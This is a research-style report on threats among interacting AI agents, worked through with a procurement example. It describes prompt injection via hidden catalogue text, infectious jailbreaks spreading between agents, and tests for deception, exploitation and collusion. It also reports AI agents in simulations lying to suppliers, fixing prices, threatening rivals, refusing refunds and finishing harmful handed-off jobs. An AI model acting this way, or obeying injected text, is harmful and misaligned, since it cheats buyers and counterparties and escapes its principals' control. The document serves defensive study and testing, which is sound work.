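# Threats between interacting AI agents, in competition and in cooperation

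## What the threats are and how to sort them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools and observes the result. The tools might be a web browser, a mailbox or a bank's payment interface, and the software around the model turns its text into actions and the outcomes back into text. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they affect one another, whether through messages or through something they share, such as a folder or a market. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that the failures of such a system cannot be reduced to failures of its individual agents, so checking each agent alone is not enough.

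In mid-2026, industry representatives told Reid and colleagues that some organisations had several agents but few had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent hands parts of a job to others. That may change. Anthropic, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), called an increase in real-world interactions between agents imminent. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, expects those interactions to shift from mostly cooperative ones to ones in which the parties' interests only partly align.

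Suppose a firm wants 400 laptops and uses three agents to buy them. A research agent reads catalogues and reviews online and writes a shortlist to a shared folder. A negotiation agent reads the shortlist, has the firm's maximum price, and exchanges offers with the selling agents of four suppliers, A to D. A payment agent reads the agreed order from the same folder and can send money. The firm is the principal of its three agents, and each supplier is the principal of its selling agent. The firm's agents cooperate because they share a goal. The negotiation agent competes with each selling agent over price, since a better price for one side is worse for the other, but both sides prefer a deal to no deal.

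Now suppose that supplier C adds a line to its catalogue page, in white letters on a white background, telling any purchasing assistant to rank C first. If the research agent obeys, C has carried out a prompt injection, which means it has placed text where an agent will read it and the agent has followed that text as an instruction. This works because the model receives its principal's request and the contents of the page as one stream of words. Google's *Focus on Agents* treats telling trusted commands apart from the surrounding material as a primary security challenge for agents.

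A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its safety training would have it refuse, such as forging an invoice. C's hidden line is not a jailbreak, because ranking a supplier first is harmless in itself. A model that refuses everything it should could still follow the line, even though it came from someone with no right to give the order. An attacker can also inject text that contains a jailbreak, and if that text makes the agent pass it on to other agents, it is called an infectious jailbreak.

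### Competitive and cooperative threats

*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a book-length survey, sorts threats by where they arise. Intrinsic threats arise inside the agent, whether in its language model, the parts that take in text, images or sound, or the parts that act. Extrinsic threats arise in the agent's interactions with its memory, its physical or digital environment, and other agents. For example, a jailbreak of the negotiation agent's model is intrinsic, while a false document in the store from which the agent retrieves past contracts is extrinsic. The survey further divides interactions with other agents into competitive and cooperative ones.

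Competition brings four threats. The first is deception. For example, supplier A's agent invents a rival buyer, and the negotiation agent hurries into a bad deal. The second is exploiting an opponent's policy, which is the learned or written rule that determines what an agent does based on what it observes. If the negotiation agent always splits the difference, a selling agent that notices this will open with an absurdly high price. The third is denial of service, which means flooding an agent with requests until it can no longer do its job. A supplier could benefit from this when a rival is about to make a better offer. The fourth is covert collusion, in which the four selling agents coordinate to keep prices high although the market's rules require them to compete.

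The cooperative threats can arise without an opponent, although an opponent may benefit from them. Agents can leak information, as when the research agent finds the firm's maximum price in the shared folder and includes it in an enquiry to supplier B. Errors can spread, as when the research agent mistakes a price without tax for a price with tax and the other two agents rely on the figure. One compromised agent can endanger the rest, for instance if C's hidden line gets into the shortlist and then reaches the payment agent. Agents can also synchronise poorly, so that the payment agent pays for an order that the negotiation agent has just revised.

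This checklist is useful, but there is less evidence behind it than it suggests. The survey's public reading list, FoundationAgents' *Awesome-Foundation-Agents*, is arranged under the survey's own headings. Under competition it has five works, two of which are not about language models. The one on exploiting a policy, from 2022, attacks deep reinforcement learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and reward, and the one on denial of service comes from control engineering. Under cooperation it has only two works, one on machine-written falsehoods polluting information sources and one on an infectious jailbreak, and nothing on leaks or poor synchronisation. So for about half of the eight threats, the reading list gives reason to worry but no measurements on current agents.

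Later work has filled some of the gaps. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes a live laboratory study of language-model agents with email accounts, file systems and persistent memory. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes as attackers. The eleven cases reported include disclosure of sensitive information, denial of service and unsafe behaviour that spread from one agent to another. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these things happen with real agents but not how often.

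Dividing threats into competition and cooperation also has a problem that more evidence would not fix, because the same threat can arise in both. *AI Agents Under Threat* (2024), an earlier survey, divided threats between agents the same way and put Morris II, a worm that copies malicious inputs from agent to agent, under cooperation. But such a worm only needs one agent to read what another writes. The negotiation agent reads the selling agents' messages, so the worm can spread through that competitive link as easily as through the folder. Leaks can also occur in both settings. The maximum price is most likely to leak during the bargaining itself. One reason, according to Reid and colleagues, is that developers train language models for conversation with a single user, and the models do not reliably keep separate what they may tell each of several counterparties.

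Collusion, a threat associated with competition, can also arise in cooperative systems. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion in systems whose agents are supposed to cooperate. Some of its prompts tell certain agents that they belong to a secret coalition and should maximise the coalition's reward, and the harsher versions permit them to mislead everyone else. "Competitive" and "cooperative" describe the relationship between two agents, while contagion, leakage and collusion happen along a channel. Someone who classifies contagion as a cooperative threat may never test competitive channels for it.

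Both headings also assume that the principal means well. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the hacking group GTG-1002, whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used Claude to split an espionage operation into harmless-looking subtasks and had other instances of Claude carry them out. The harm came from the agents cooperating well, without any of them deceiving or infecting another.

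### Sorting by the way a system fails

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts failures by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and how far their objectives coincide. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate when cooperation is desirable and the agents have the same objectives. Conflict is the same failure when their objectives partly differ. Collusion is cooperation between agents that ought to compete, as in a market.

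Miscoordination can happen even when each agent is doing the right thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where cars pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, where they pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict more broadly than everyday usage does, though in one respect more narrowly. Their definition covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have made at least one party better off and none worse off. A negotiation that collapses when buyer and seller could both have gained is therefore a conflict. But if supplier A's agent lies to get an extra 100 dollars per laptop and the sale goes through, there may be no conflict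 under this definition, because the firm loses exactly what A gains and no other price would suit both better. The firm would still think something had gone wrong. Hammond and colleagues judge outcomes from the standpoint of the whole group, which a regulator may prefer. A purchasing manager needs the standpoint of one party with something to lose, which fits Liu and colleagues' list of competitive threats.

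Beside the three failure modes stand seven risk factors, conditions that make the failures more likely:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know what others do not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or market success favours bad conduct;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
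- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that no member has;
- multi-agent security, the new openings for attack that a group of agents creates.

The two schemes fit together only in part. The assignments below follow Hammond and colleagues' definitions, though some of them are matters of judgement.

| Threat in Liu and colleagues | Their heading | Failure mode in Hammond and colleagues | Closest risk factor |
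|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Competitive | Conflict, if a mutual gain is lost | Information asymmetries |
| Exploiting a policy | Competitive | Conflict, if a mutual gain is lost | Multi-agent security |
| Denial of service | Competitive | Conflict | Multi-agent security |
| Covert collusion | Competitive | Collusion | Selection pressures, multi-agent security |
| Leaks | Cooperative | None | Multi-agent security |
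| Spreading errors | Cooperative | None | Network effects |
| One compromised agent | Cooperative | None | Network effects, multi-agent security |
| Poor synchronisation | Cooperative | Miscoordination | Information asymmetries |

Three of the four cooperative threats match none of Hammond and colleagues' failure modes, which are defined by the agents' objectives. An agent that passes on a jailbreak is vulnerable but has no objective in doing so, so Hammond and colleagues treat infectious attacks under two risk factors, network effects and multi-agent security. Liu and colleagues' eight threats, in turn, omit some problems that the risk factors cover. The most important is correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model or a context, without any of them having infected another. The eight threats also omit feedback loops and the ruin of a shared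 resource by agents that each take a little too much.

How long a test result stays valid also depends on the failure mode. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models become more capable, since better models communicate better. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively.

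### Who is able to apply a defence

What the firm can do about a threat depends on how the agents are governed, which neither scheme covers. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance, based on the minimum that applies between any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can impose whatever measures it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, often set by a central operator. In open environments, no authority covers everyone, and each organisation has to contain and verify its own interactions with unknown parties, helped by whatever voluntary standards exist.

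The same defence is easier to impose in some settings than in others. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text, so that an empty or odd field stops the process. The firm can require this immediately between its research and payment agents. It can require the four selling agents to do the same only if they all trade on a marketplace whose operator agrees. On the open web, it can refuse messages in any other form, but some suppliers may then not reply.

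Organisations can easily mistake their tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human suppliers or customers may appear to fall under singular governance even though a supplier or customer has begun to use an agent. The firm's own software has not changed, but the system now includes an agent that the firm does not govern.

### A procedure for sorting

These schemes combine into three questions: whose goals does each agent serve, what can it read and write, and who can stop it? The questions work best when applied to one link between two agents at a time. The purchasing system as a whole is neither competitive nor cooperative, so labeling it as either would hide half of the threats.

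The first way to sort threats is by whose goals the agents serve, because that determines what counts as failure. The firm's three agents serve one principal, so the threats among them are miscoordination, leaks and the spread of errors. The negotiation agent and each selling agent serve different principals, which adds deception, exploitation and denial of service. The firm should also expect least from off-the-shelf models in these dealings, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers do not currently train language-model agents for strategic dealings with competing or adversarial agents. The selling agents serve four rivals, so the firm has to reverse its usual assumption and treat successful cooperation among them as the failure.

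What each agent can read and write determines how a threat can travel, whatever the agents' goals. The research agent reads the open web and writes to the folder; the payment agent reads the folder and moves money. This creates a path from supplier C's catalogue page to the firm's bank account, even though C's selling agent and the payment agent never communicate directly. The last step of that path is the dangerous one because, as Reid and colleagues observe, agents tend to assume that a request from an upstream agent has its principal's approval. The question of what each agent can read and write must also cover indirect channels. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated across separate evaluation runs through public code repositories. In the example, if the suppliers publish their prices,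 each selling agent can read the others' prices and write its own, which may be all they need for tacit collusion, since it involves no communication.

Who can stop a threat depends on which link it uses. The firm can stop threats on every link between its own agents. It can forbid the payment agent to act on free text and require a person to approve any large order, the same separation of duties that companies already apply to staff. The firm controls only one end of the links between its negotiation agent and the selling agents. It can keep the maximum price out of the negotiation agent's context, enforce the limit in separate software, and cap the number of messages it accepts, but it cannot make supplier A's agent honest. It has no control over the links among the four selling agents and probably cannot see them. If those agents trade on a common marketplace, the operator can log their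 messages and exclude offenders. Otherwise, the firm can compare their bids with prices elsewhere, buy from a fifth supplier, or complain to a competition authority.

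## Testing competing agents for deception, exploitation and collusion

The firm in the purchasing example cannot make the four selling agents honest, so it has to test its own negotiation agent beforehand. It needs to know whether the agent believes lies and whether an opponent that has studied the agent can exploit it. It also needs to know whether sellers like these compete with one another at all. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another, so each test needs its own design.

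### Deception

To measure how easily an agent falls for lies, a tester has to know the truth, control how often the liar lies, and give the agent some way to detect the lies. Anthropic ran such an experiment in August 2026. A listener agent makes ten to fifteen scored decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot observe. It relies on four scouts, which are scripts, not language models. Each scout reports on part of this world, such as the speed on a certain route, with some overlap between scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a source may be unreliable, but sooner or later a lie contradicts an honest report.

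Two baselines help interpret the scores. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports and ignores contradictions. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports once contradictions with two other scouts reveal the liar. As the liar lied more often, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between naive trust and perfect detection. Even an agent that believes everything does well when the liar rarely lies, so a tester should vary the rate of lying and measure how steeply accuracy falls.

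This set-up makes the listener's task easy, because three of its four sources are honest and the liar does not choose when to lie. A real supplier could quote honestly for months and then lie once, about the largest order. It could also lie about something nobody else can check, such as an offer from a rival buyer. A good score shows that an agent notices contradictions, but not that it knows whom to trust.

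The obvious defence is to give the agent at least two independent sources for any claim that could change its decision, and to keep a record across deals of whose claims turned out false. As Anthropic puts it, agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose. Telling the agent to be more suspicious is riskier, because it may then dismiss an honest source that contradicts everyone else.

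The firm should also test whether its agent lies to others. O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023) was an early attempt at such a test, using a text game in which players locked in a house look for a key while one of them, secretly the killer, tries to eliminate the rest. The survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to banish. More advanced models were more effective killers in 18 of 24 pairwise comparisons, apparently because they argued more persuasively and not because they moved differently. Because the killer is instructed to do harm, the game measures the ability to deceive but provides little evidence of whether an agent would lie when its principal has only asked for a good price.

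### Exploitation

An agent can do well against nearly every opponent and still lose badly to one. Suppose the earlier negotiation agent, which always splits the difference, opens at 800 dollars per laptop. A seller that opens at 1,000 gets 900, and over a hundred such sellers the agent looks competent. But a seller that has worked out the rule can open at 1,400 and get 1,100. An ordinary test misses this if none of its sellers look for the rule, because it only estimates the agent's average result over some set of opponents. To measure exploitability, a tester has to search for the agent's worst result over all possible opponents.

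The best-known search of this kind targeted KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, although it did not play Go well in the ordinary sense. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. Human players learned the trick and won with it too. KataGo had become strong by playing against copies of itself, which did not exploit this weakness, so the training had not removed it.

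*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three later defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Stopping known attacks is therefore little evidence of robustness until the repaired system has been tested against a new attacker. Go is also an easy case because it has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, whereas a negotiation in free text gives an attacker far more to try.

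*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft Research built for language-model agents. About a hundred customer agents looked for services such as restaurant meals among some three hundred business agents, and the experiments measured how much value the customers got for their money. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. This made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer, so a seller who knows this has no need to improve its product. Some businesses also tried fake credentials, false claims of popularity and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative seller when it used prompt injection.

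These models are now old, so the test's design is more useful than its scores. The manipulations were also written in advance. A seller that could practise against a fixed copy of the buyer would probably find more effective ones, so even a perfect score is a weak guarantee that the buyer will resist manipulation.

Some defences work without making the model smarter. The firm can hold back all offers until a deadline and then show them to the agent together, in random order, so that suppliers gain no advantage by bidding early. It can also limit how many times a supplier may reopen negotiations, because a supplier needs repeated attempts to find a weakness. If a supplier still out-negotiates the agent, the price limit enforced outside the agent caps the loss.

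### Collusion and the arithmetic of a price cut

Here the tester evaluates the sellers as a group and needs to know what price they would reach if they competed. A small game provides that benchmark.

Four sellers can each buy a product for 10. Every round, 100 buyers each want one unit, will pay up to 20, and buy from the cheapest seller. Sellers who tie for the lowest price split the buyers equally. If the game lasts one round, the price should fall to 10, because at any higher shared price a seller gains by charging slightly less than the others.

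Repetition changes this. If all four charge 20, each serves 25 buyers and earns 250 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 19.99 takes all 100 buyers and earns 999, almost 1,000. Suppose the other three then charge 10 for ever after, so that the cheat earns nothing more. Whether cheating pays now depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Staying loyal is worth

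250 + 250δ + 250δ² + … = 250 / (1 − δ).

The cartel holds if this is at least 1,000, so δ must be at least 0.75. With n sellers, each earns 1/n of the joint profit, and the same steps give δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. That is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. The agreed price cancels out, so the minimum δ is the same whether the sellers agree on 12 or 20.

Agents that reprice every few minutes have a δ very close to 1, because profits lose almost no value over so short a delay. Adding a few more sellers will therefore not by itself make a cartel impossible. Slower detection of price cuts does more to prevent one. If rivals need two rounds to notice a cut, the cheating seller collects almost 1,000 twice, and the threshold for four sellers rises from 0.75 to about 0.87. This arithmetic only shows when collusion can last. Charging 10 in every round is also an equilibrium, so testing is needed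 to find out whether agents reach the high price.

Competing agents often collude on prices in tests. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices repeatedly without exchanging messages. Nobody told the agents to collude, yet they settled above the competitive price, and harmless-looking changes to the prompt moved that price up or down. In 2026 Anthropic put three to eight agents into a similar game, all with the same wholesale price and each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

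Anthropic calls the second result collusion, but matching prices alone do not establish that. Sellers competing as hard as possible also charge the same price, at cost, and Anthropic does not report the price its agents settled on. Even a high price would not be conclusive, since *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that some learning programs end up at high prices because they explored too little, without any sophisticated coordination.

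A tester can help tell these cases apart by using a scripted seller that undercuts the others for a few rounds and then returns to the old price. Agents that keep charging 20 while selling nothing are just bad at pricing. If they cut their prices in response and raise them again once the script does, they are behaving much like the cartel in the game. A safety test should count this as collusion whether or not the agents exchange messages, because buyers lose the same amount. It also fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion as cooperation among agents that ought to compete. Competition law usually requires some form of agreement, so a regulator may have no case against silent matching, and a marketplace operator who only reads the agents' messages would miss it. Agents may also hide an agreement in messages that look innocent.

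Results from such games should be interpreted with some caution. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that classic games probably appear in models' training data, that irrelevant changes in wording affect the outcome, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An agent may also fail to collude only because it is a poor strategist, in which case the result offers no reassurance about more capable models.

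### Written bans and enforced rules

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether a simple remedy, banning collusion in the prompt, would stop it. They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of each of two goods to produce. They could not message each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm producing only one good and leaving the other to its rival.

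Some specialisation is normal when the firms' costs differ. The experimenters therefore calculated what two firms acting independently would produce and used this as a baseline. They measured how far each run exceeded it in specialisation and in concentration, which is the degree to which one firm dominates the market for a good. They graded the excess from 0 to 4, where 4 is severe collusion. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

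| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Mean grade | Mean total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 | 79,829 |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.02 | 76,711 |
| Publicly enforced rules | 5.6% | 1.82 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Under the enforced rules, a fixed program with no language model checked the public market data for signs of collusion. A second program applied penalties from a published list: a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then temporary exclusion from the market. Both firms received notice of their standing every round, and a firm could restore its standing by competing again.

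To deter collusion, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must at least equal the extra profit from colluding. In the game with four sellers, colluding earns each seller an extra 250 a round. If the monitor catches one colluding round in four, the penalty must be at least 1,000. A fine equal to the round's whole profit would be far too small unless a heavier penalty followed.

The drop from 50% to 5.6% is large, but it took repeated enforcement. The programs issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs needed at least one intervention. The monitor and the grades also measure the same two things, specialisation and concentration, so firms could have improved their grades by staying just under the monitor's thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. The fall in profits suggests that some competition returned, though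 the fines account for part of that fall. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works with more than two firms or with firms that can communicate.

Choosing suppliers whose agents run on different models may not protect a buyer from collusion. Anthropic suspects that agents collude easily because they act so alike, but in the Cournot market, pairs of agents on different models colluded about as much as pairs on the same model. Enforcement is more promising, so the firm has a reason to buy through a marketplace whose operator fines colluding sellers.

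### Training an agent to stand its ground

Because agents are gullible and exploitable, developers have a reason to train them against hostile opponents. Anthropic did so, with an awkward result in Vending-Bench, a family of simulations by the testing company Andon Labs. In these simulations, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In Vending-Bench 2, one model runs the business alone and deals with suppliers by email. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can write to one another.

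According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, training Claude to resist adversarial agents led it to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena, and this conduct disappeared once Anthropic dropped the training for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives a narrower account. It states that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It discusses this in connection with Vending-Bench 2 and does not mention cartels. Because Opus 4.7 had both kinds of training, nobody outside the company can tell which was responsible.

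Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and that the other deceptive conduct was gone. In one run, the model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it refused to do something unethical, its refusal seemed to be driven more by the risk of a penalty than by principle. This fits the Cournot result, where penalties worked but a written ban did not. However, the model often identified its setting as a simulation, so its conduct with real customers could differ.

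Removing the training hurt Opus 4.8's business results. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. At the highest reasoning setting, it ended the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The lost training may not explain the whole gap. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it had to condense its memory more often and lost information. At a lower setting it made $5,787, still less than Opus 4.7's $7,971.

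Tests of later models have not settled the matter. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released in June, as a step back towards the earlier conduct. In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, recounts how Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks bought at $1.50 for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14, the same price cut as in the four-seller game. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one, according to Vending Times (2026). Customers gain when a price-fixing agreement collapses, so a count of broken promises is a poor measure of harm, but it does show that the agents' promises were unreliable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had rated it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit, so a good audit result evidently does not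 replace a test among competitors.

By September the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models, though they met in only four Arena games. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Developers could penalise such lies during training, but the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that models are under pressure to misbehave more subtly as long as bad conduct earns a high reward. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skill without the dishonesty. Anyone choosing a model for a negotiation agent should ask how much money it lost to scammers and how often it lied in the same runs.

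## Testing whether jailbreaks and falsehoods spread between agents

A negotiation agent that no seller can cheat may still do harm if it trusts a poisoned note from the firm's own research agent. For a harmful input to spread, one agent has to take it in, keep it in its context or in a file, and later put it into something that another agent reads. The second agent then has to do the same. Supplier C's hidden line could reach the payment agent this way. The input stops spreading if any step fails, so a tester should log every step instead of only checking whether the last agent misbehaved. A harmless input is enough for the test, such as an instruction to end every note with a certain word.

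Falsehoods can spread between agents the same way jailbreaks do. Safety training protects less against them, because an agent can pass on a wrong price, for example, without doing anything forbidden.

### A million agents and one picture

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed how fast an infectious jailbreak can spread in a simulation. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that reads text and images. Each agent had a short chat history and an album of up to ten recent images. Each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and added the image to its own album.

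Gu and colleagues then altered a picture, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an agent holding it would tend to choose it for the next conversation and an agent seeing it would tend to produce a harmful sentence fixed in advance. Ordinary conversation copied the picture from album to album without further intervention. In a population of 256, nearly every agent had produced the sentence by round 24. Malicious instructions in plain words infected no agents.

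In the largest run, with a million agents, the infection reached almost all of them after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing, Gu and colleagues started this run with the picture in 1,024 albums, although the paper's main claim is that one picture in one agent is enough. By their formula, starting from a single agent would have added about 14 rounds if every contact passed the picture on, so the shortcut hardly weakens the result.

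### The contagion model

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents that carry the infection, β is the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round. With N agents, there are N/2 conversations per round. A conversation can spread the infection only if the questioner carries it and the answerer does not, which has probability c(1 − c). This gives the first term. The second term is recovery, which happens in the simulation when newer images push the harmful one out of an agent's album.

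If β is greater than 2γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the infection dies out.

Take 1,000 agents, one of them infected, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. At first each infected agent produces 0.4 new infections per round and has a 0.1 chance of recovering, so the number of infected agents grows by about 30% a round. The share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%, where recoveries balance new infections. The time it takes to reach half of that, 37.5%, is

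T = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ln N + ln(c(β − 2γ) / (β − 2γ − cβ))] = 3.33 × (6.91 − 0.29) ≈ 22 rounds.

A population of a million would need only about 23 more rounds. If γ is 0.5 instead of 0.1, 2γ exceeds β and the infection disappears.

The equation describes averages, but a single infected agent may recover before it passes anything on. In the example, chance events like this end the outbreak about one time in six. A tester who infects one agent and sees no spread should therefore repeat the test many times.

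The model also assumes that agents meet at random, that they are all alike, and that β and γ stay constant, which is true of few real systems. The firm's agents share a folder, and if a hundred agents read the same folder, it could infect all of them in one round. Some models are more easily infected than others, but using a mixture of models may not prevent the spread. When Gu and colleagues ran half the agents on a second model and designed the picture to work on both, almost all the agents still became infected. The equation is also of little use in a system of three agents, because it describes averages over many. In such a system, the tester should instead count how often a test input gets from the research agent to the payment agent.

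### From pictures to messages and rumours

Most agents exchange text. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites *Prompt Infection* (2024), in which messages replicate between agents, as the text counterpart of *Agent Smith*.

False beliefs can spread between agents even when every original message is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read true fragments, infer connections between them, and pass the result on as fact. For example, the research agent might read that supplier B delayed a shipment in March and that B's finance director left the same month. It might then write in the folder that B is in financial trouble, and the negotiation agent would drop B. Checking the sources would not reveal the error, because each one is accurate. The firm could require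 its agents to record what they read separately from what they concluded, so that the next agent can see that no source reported financial trouble.

### How easily newer agents pass things on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested ideas that spread by persuasion. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them standing instructions (a system prompt) to promote an idea. That agent could only send messages. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. Another language model had rewritten the prompts over many generations, keeping those that spread their ideas best. They counted an agent as infected if its memory file contained a clear argument for the idea at the end.

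The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. But resistance to one kind of content did not guarantee resistance to another. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, keeping only their files. The infectious messages told agents to take a specific action, such as running an unknown installation script. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to these messages as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 refused them all.

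In the pairs experiment, the spread of an infection also depended on where the agent had saved the message. Agents that had copied it into the file that forms part of their system prompt infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in 17%, mostly because they did not mention it again. Testers should therefore check whether an agent can rewrite its own standing instructions, and operators should normally forbid this.

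Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They found several attempts to spread such messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but none was very successful. Their own method also failed to produce a message that spread in a replica of Moltbook. The Cooperative AI Foundation reads the study as showing that such spread is easy to mitigate for now, but adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise among real agents.

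Two later studies are less reassuring. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a harmful objective in one session and checked whether they acted on it in a later one. They did so in 21% of runs with Claude Opus 5, 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 58% on average across ten models. In this case the agent passes the objective to its own future sessions, so clearing its context doesn't solve the problem if it has already left itself notes.

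The other is the study by Wu and colleagues, published in September, which measures separately how often agents start something harmful and how often they continue it. Its 20 scenarios cover office and technical work such as refunds and software releases. In the handoff condition, the agent received a half-finished job from a model with weakened refusals. The job stopped just before a forbidden action, and the only new instruction was to continue. In two comparison conditions, the agent received either a normal task or a direct request for the same harmful action.

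| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after a handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and even 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. Still, three of the four models were far more likely to finish a harmful job than to accept one. A tester who only asks the payment agent to make a fraudulent transfer would miss this. The tester should also give the agent an order that looks approved, with the transfer already prepared.

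In a smaller follow-up, Wu and colleagues truncated the work that one agent handed to another. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases in which the fragment ended with a complete command, and in none of the 38 in which it did not. This limited evidence suggests that agents should hand over facts and let the recipient decide how to act on them. The study covers a single handoff, so it shows that an agent can be susceptible but not that the harm spreads through further handoffs.

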